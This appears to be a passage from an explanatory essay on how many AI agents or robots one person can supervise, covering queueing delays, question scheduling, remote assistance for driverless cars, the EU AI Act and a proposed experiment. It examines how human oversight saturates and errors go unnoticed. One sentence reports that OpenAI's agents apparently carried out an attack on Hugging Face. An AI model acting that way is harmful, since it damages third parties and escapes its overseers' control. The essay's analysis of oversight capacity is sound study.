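This is an upper limit, and it assumes that the robots are all alike and work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help all the others. Suppose three agents each need 3 minutes of help and a fourth can work alone for only 6 minutes. One person can't manage all four, because helping the first three takes 9 minutes.

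A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also warn that a more independent robot may need such elaborate instructions that the person saves no time. Developers who write long specifications for their agents should therefore count the time spent writing them as interaction time.

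Neglect time is also harder to measure for an agent than for a robot that stops at a tree. After the agent in the deletion job writes the wrong cutoff date, it keeps working and looks productive. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with a robot that moves quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end.

### Time lost to waiting and not noticing

The basic formula assumes that the person responds the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the delays:

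fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Once an operator had selected a drone that needed help, dealing with it took 81.5 seconds on average. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, but the time that problems went unnoticed averaged 263.7 seconds. This unnoticed time made up 63% of all the delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

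Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operator used. The drop was 36% with the most automated display, where the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. For the agent with a neglect time of 12 minutes, an average wait of 3 minutes would reduce the fan-out from 5 to 3.

Another display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A dashboard that forecasts an employee's workload could cause the same problem.

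Only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying their numbers to other settings. But their distinction between queuing and not noticing also applies to agents. If an employee has to approve each call, the calls wait in a queue. An employee who monitors the agent instead may not notice a problem in time.

### A queue of questions

Suppose each agent asks four questions an hour, including approval requests, and the person takes 3 minutes to answer each question. One agent then needs 12 minutes of attention an hour, so five agents fill the person's time. That matches the fan-out of 5, but it works only if the questions arrive one at a time and at even intervals. In practice, two may arrive at once and then none for ten minutes.

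A standard queueing model allows for this by assuming that questions arrive at random and that answering times vary. If λ questions arrive per hour and the person can answer μ per hour, then

average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With four agents, λ is 16 and μ is 20, so the average wait is 16 / (20 × (20 − 16)) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The last column of the table gives the total delay that one extra question adds to all the others.

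| Agents | Share of the person's time | Average wait before an answer | Delay to others from one extra question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| 2 | 40% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 4.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The fourth agent takes no more of the person's time than the third, but adding it nearly triples the wait. It also makes the person busy more than 70% of the time, and several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators performed significantly worse above that level. On these figures, three agents may be a more realistic limit than five.

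These waits depend on the model's assumptions. If every answer took exactly 3 minutes, the average wait with four agents would be 6 minutes. In the model, agents also keep raising questions while earlier ones are waiting. If each agent instead stops until it gets its answer, then runs for an average of 15 minutes before asking again, the average wait with four agents falls to about 2 minutes, but each agent is stopped for about a quarter of the time. Even with more agents, a person who gives 20 answers an hour can keep an average of only five running, because each answer allows an average of 15 minutes of work.

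### Making room by asking less

A company can have one person supervise more agents by raising the threshold for asking that person a question. If each agent asks two questions an hour instead of four, eight agents produce the same 16 questions an hour as four did before, and the average wait is still 12 minutes.

The questions the agents no longer ask would have exposed some of their errors. In this invented example, each agent makes four wrong calls in a 40-hour week. The person sees 90% of them at the lower threshold and 70% at the higher one, and catches 60% of those they see.

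| | Four agents, four questions an hour each | Eight agents, two questions an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls per week | 16 | 32 |
| Never shown to the person | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Shown, but approved | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Total that run | 7.4 | 18.6 |

The number of errors that run unseen rises sixfold, although the person is no busier. The total number of wrong calls that run rises partly because twice as many agents are at work, but the number per agent also rises, from 1.8 to 2.3 a week. The company may decide that the agents' extra work is worth those errors, but a report on the person's workload or the length of the queue would not reveal them.

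Crandall and colleagues describe the same trade-off for robots. Someone who accepts worse average performance can leave each robot alone for longer and so manage more of them. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the accepted level of performance is reported with it.

### Agents that share one person's attention

The queueing model treats all questions as equally important. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models which question a person should answer first and when an agent should ask at all. In its main example, each agent handles a purchase but lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager would accept. The agent can search old records for the fact, ask the manager, or do other parts of the task in the meantime. A central program tries to minimise the combined cost of delays, searches, questions and answers.

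The paper finds that how often agents ask questions is a poor measure of how well they use a person's attention. An agent with nothing else to do may be right to search the records before asking the manager. If it also has prices to calculate, it may do better to ask immediately, because the manager can answer while it works. In one example, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% with this extra work, even though the agent makes the best choice in both cases.

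Letting an agent withdraw a question can also increase the number of answers the manager gives, because an agent that can keep searching after it asks has less reason to hold back from asking. In another example, this option again raises the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75%, but it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A company that preferred the agents that asked least would choose the design with the higher total cost.

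Answering one question also delays the other tasks, so the best order depends on all the waiting tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang show this with three tasks, where the manager answers one question per period and a single search determines whether the records contain the missing fact.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
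| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the manager should start with B, for an expected loss of 7.36 compared with 7.65. While the manager answers B, A will probably find the fact it needs in the records, so the manager can answer C next. A and B are the same in both cases, so no priority score based on each task alone can always give the right order.

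Wang, Liu and Wang built a scheduling rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. The cost of a rule that planned for each task separately was about 1% higher than the new rule's. In a test with larger groups of tasks, the new rule's cost advantage over that rule grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

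They also tried the rule on purchasing tasks carried out by GPT-6.1 Sol, with a script in place of the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was rarely available, the rule cost 11.2% less than planning for each task separately, but that setting had only ten groups of tasks and the saving varied widely. The rule saved nothing when searching was equally expensive but the manager was always available.

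The model makes strong assumptions:

- Every human answer and every successful search is correct.
- An agent never proceeds on a guess.
- The manager is available at random, and answers at most one question per period.
- The program knows how likely each search is to succeed and how often the manager is available.

The model assumes that the manager never tires, so the fiftieth answer is as reliable as the first. It also assumes that agents can identify exactly what information they lack. But the agent in the deletion job had no question about the cutoff date, so better scheduling would not have revealed the error. The model can help decide the order of questions, but not how many approvals a person can judge well.

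### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already operate with far fewer remote assistants than vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person.

The ratio doesn't measure fan-out, because some of the cars may have been parked or charging and it doesn't show how often the others needed help. If all 3,000 were driving at once, the staff could give each car at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, or 59 seconds if they were to be busy less than 70% of the time. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each response takes.

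Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators of driverless vehicles in the United States how often people intervene. None disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The website Human Progress argues that the 70 staff prove the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio of staff to cars limits how much help the cars can get, but it would be the same if the staff were overloaded and answering too quickly.

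A well-timed question can still get a wrong answer. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

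The car had stopped correctly and sent a short, specific question, so the person's answer made the outcome worse than waiting would have. The case doesn't establish that workload caused the mistake. Remote staff also weren't alone in making such errors, since five other vehicles passed the bus. Waymo had already recalled its cars in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Under fan-out formulas, an interaction is successful once the vehicle is moving again, so this wrong answer would count as quick and efficient.

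### Developers with several agents

Software developers have similarly begun to supervise multiple agents. Wang, Liu and Wang cite usage data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which show people giving tasks to several agents at once and following each in its own thread. They also cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees described handling competing requests from agents and building tools to sort them.

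Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and identified waiting as a separate stage of supervision. The framework the researchers started from, which engineers had developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, doesn't include this stage. A developer waiting for one agent could start another. But each developer brought a single task for a session of about 40 minutes, so the study can't show how many agents one person could supervise well.

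Park and colleagues found that some developers on Reddit have other agents do part of the supervising. This could mean fewer questions reach a person, but a checking agent built on the same model as the agent it checks may make the same mistake.

There is even less evidence on accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people supervise three agents at once, but no comparison group supervised one at a time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to watch several vehicles, robots or agents under time pressure. It also reports that the time available to intervene is consistently one of the best predictors of how well a remote operator takes over, often better than experience.

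Problems with large groups of agents can also go unnoticed for much longer than in the drone experiment. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, began on 11 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article sets no maximum number of systems per person. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

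These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a customer database would probably fall outside both groups.

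Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars and have since relaxed the rule. It is a secondary source and doesn't quote the legal text. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it treats a car that needs help once a week the same as one that needs it every ten minutes, and it doesn't guarantee that the operator is paying attention.

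### Why there is no single threshold

The rule for one agent was to ask when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. With several agents, a question from one also delays the others, so the right threshold for asking depends on the number of agents.

In the earlier example, one call in 500 is wrong, a wrong call costs $5,000, and checking a call costs $2 and saves $6 on average. If an hour of delay to an agent's work costs $10, then with three agents, one extra check costs about $3.90, because it delays the others by 11 minutes in total. The check is still worth making. With four agents, the delay is an hour and the check costs $12, twice what it saves. The company could skip the check, but it might do better to run three agents.

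A change in the stakes or the error rate can reverse that result. If a wrong call costs $50,000, the check saves an average of $60 and is worth making with either three or four agents. If only one call in 5,000 is wrong and the loss is still $5,000, the check saves an average of $0.60 and isn't worth its $2 cost even with a single agent.

Switching between tasks also takes time. Crandall and colleagues note that a person returning to a robot needs time to catch up, and that the robot's performance may keep falling until they do. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this catch-up time from the rest of the interaction. If catching up added one minute to each 3-minute answer, four agents would need 64 minutes of attention an hour, more than one person can give. With three agents, the average wait would rise from 4.5 minutes to 16.

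Failures may also come in groups. Richard and colleagues point out that when agents share a memory, a change in behaviour can affect all of them at once. If the 16 questions an hour arrived in batches of four instead of one at a time, the average wait would be about 35 minutes instead of 12. A shared cause can also reduce the work, because the software could combine four copies of the same question into one. But if the person answers it wrongly, all four agents will act on that answer.

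*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. A company might not notice this from its records, because people can clear a queue by checking less carefully. If the person with four agents spent 90 seconds on each question instead of 3 minutes, the average wait would fall from 12 minutes to 1 minute. The records would show short waits even if the person had stopped comparing dates. How far the hit rate falls under that pressure is the least certain quantity in the calculation and may be the most important.

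### An experiment to measure it

To find the right threshold, researchers would need to know how the hit rate changes with the number of agents and with the number of questions. Most real increases in workload raise both, so an experiment would have to vary them separately, and four groups would be enough for a start.

| | 4 questions an hour in total | 16 questions an hour in total |
|---|---|---|
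| One agent | Light load, no switching | Heavy load, no switching |
| Four agents | Light load, switching | Heavy load, switching |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of load, and comparing the rows that of switching between agents. Participants should know the work and supervise tasks like their own over several full working days. Researchers would randomly assign them to groups and plant calls with wrong arguments at random positions among correct ones. The harness would block the planted calls.

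The researchers should record the hit rate, the false alarm rate, the waiting time and the time spent on each answer. They should also plant some errors in calls that don't trigger a question, to measure how long problems go unnoticed. In a second stage, they could vary the threshold and the size of the possible loss. They could also give all four agents the same wrong note in some runs to test correlated failures.

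The main obstacle is the hours of supervision required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 45%, the researchers would need about 170 planted errors in each group. If one question in 50 contained an error, each group would need 8,500 questions. That would take each busy group about 530 hours at 16 questions an hour, and each light group about 2,100 hours at 4 an hour. The whole experiment would take more than 5,000 hours, or longer if people differ a lot in how many errors they catch.

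Planting an error in one question out of ten would cut the total to about 1,100 hours. But people miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the measured hit rates would probably be higher than in ordinary work. A company that already has hundreds of employees supervising agents could run the experiment at the lower error rate during their normal work, if the employees agreed and their managers could not see individual scores.
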